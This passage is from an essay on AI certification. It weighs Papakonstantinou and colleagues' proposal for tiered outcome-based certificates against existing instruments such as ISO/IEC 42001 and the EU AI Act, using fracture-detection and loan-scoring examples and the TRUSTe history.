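This is awkward for today's market, where companies issue many of the certificates. It also gives certifiers a reason to look official, which is easier than being strict. Approval of an issuer does not show that it is competent, and a ministry without AI specialists could issue a popular but worthless seal.

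These results don't settle whether readers know what an assessor examined. Researchers could test this by showing purchasing staff an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and asking whether anyone had measured the product's error rate. If most said yes, certifiers should move the disclaimer from the small print to the top of the page.

### The case for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to cover something readers already care about: whether a system does people any good once it is in use. They scored ten instruments, including laws, standards, tools and labels, on how far each provides what such a certificate would need. These are the scores on three of their dimensions:

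| Instrument | Impact | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation and assessment tools | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD principles and guidance | Partial | Partial | None |
| NIST's AI risk framework (United States) | Partial | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety, a benchmark for models | None | Partial | None |
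| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Swiss Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Companies' own tools | Partial | None | None |

One useful finding is that no instrument scores "strong" for impact, and none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. The scores for market signals are less convincing. ISO/IEC 42001 gets "none", even though AWS and Anthropic publicly announced their certificates, presumably because they expected customers to notice.

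The lowest tier of the proposed certificate would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already collect, such as safety tests and incident records. Each higher tier would require stronger proof of benefit, as medicine ranks a randomised trial above an expert's opinion. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also draw on LEED, which awards green buildings one of four levels without requiring a perfect result on every criterion, and on SOC 2, a voluntary security audit that became almost compulsory once large customers demanded it. LEED's partial credit, like an average score, lets strong results on some criteria offset weak results on others, so each tier should have its own minimum for every dimension that matters.

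Papakonstantinou and colleagues only partly answer the objection that benefit is hard to measure. They reply that developers already have most of the evidence and assessors need only standardise and verify it, but they acknowledge elsewhere that no mature, widely used set of measures exists for benefit. Test results and incident logs mainly record errors and harm. Their reply therefore works for the lowest tier but not for the higher tiers, which are the new part of the proposal.

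Measuring the fracture tool's effect on patients would require far more cases than the accuracy test, which used 299 fractures. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the tool reduces the share of fracture patients who go home with the fracture undetected, and the true share falls from 2% to 1.5%. A trial would need about 10,800 fracture patients with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The supplier might well have replaced the model by the time the trial ended.

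For the loan scorer, people would first have to agree on what counts as a benefit. Applicants welcome more approvals, unless many of them end up with debt they cannot repay. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the affected communities to help define benefit. That is fair, but two communities may define it differently, which would make their certificates impossible to compare.

Others object that elected legislators, not private certifiers, should decide what AI must achieve. Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer that law sets the minimum but moves slowly, so certificates can guide buyers in the meantime. They cite a Connecticut law of June 2026 that creates a pilot programme in which independent organisations check AI systems against goals set by the state. This is a good model because the legislature chooses the goals and the certifiers only check whether systems meet them.

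Purely private certification has a worse precedent. Edelman recounts that companies founded TRUSTe because they preferred it to threatened federal regulation of online privacy. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules, and the seals helped to postpone a law rather than fill the gap until one arrived.

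Private certificates also work only by influencing buyers. In a survey that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. A clear outcome certificate might help these investors, or a hospital choosing between fracture tools. A rejected loan applicant doesn't buy the scoring system and cannot reward a better one, so the law has to set the minimum standard for applicants.
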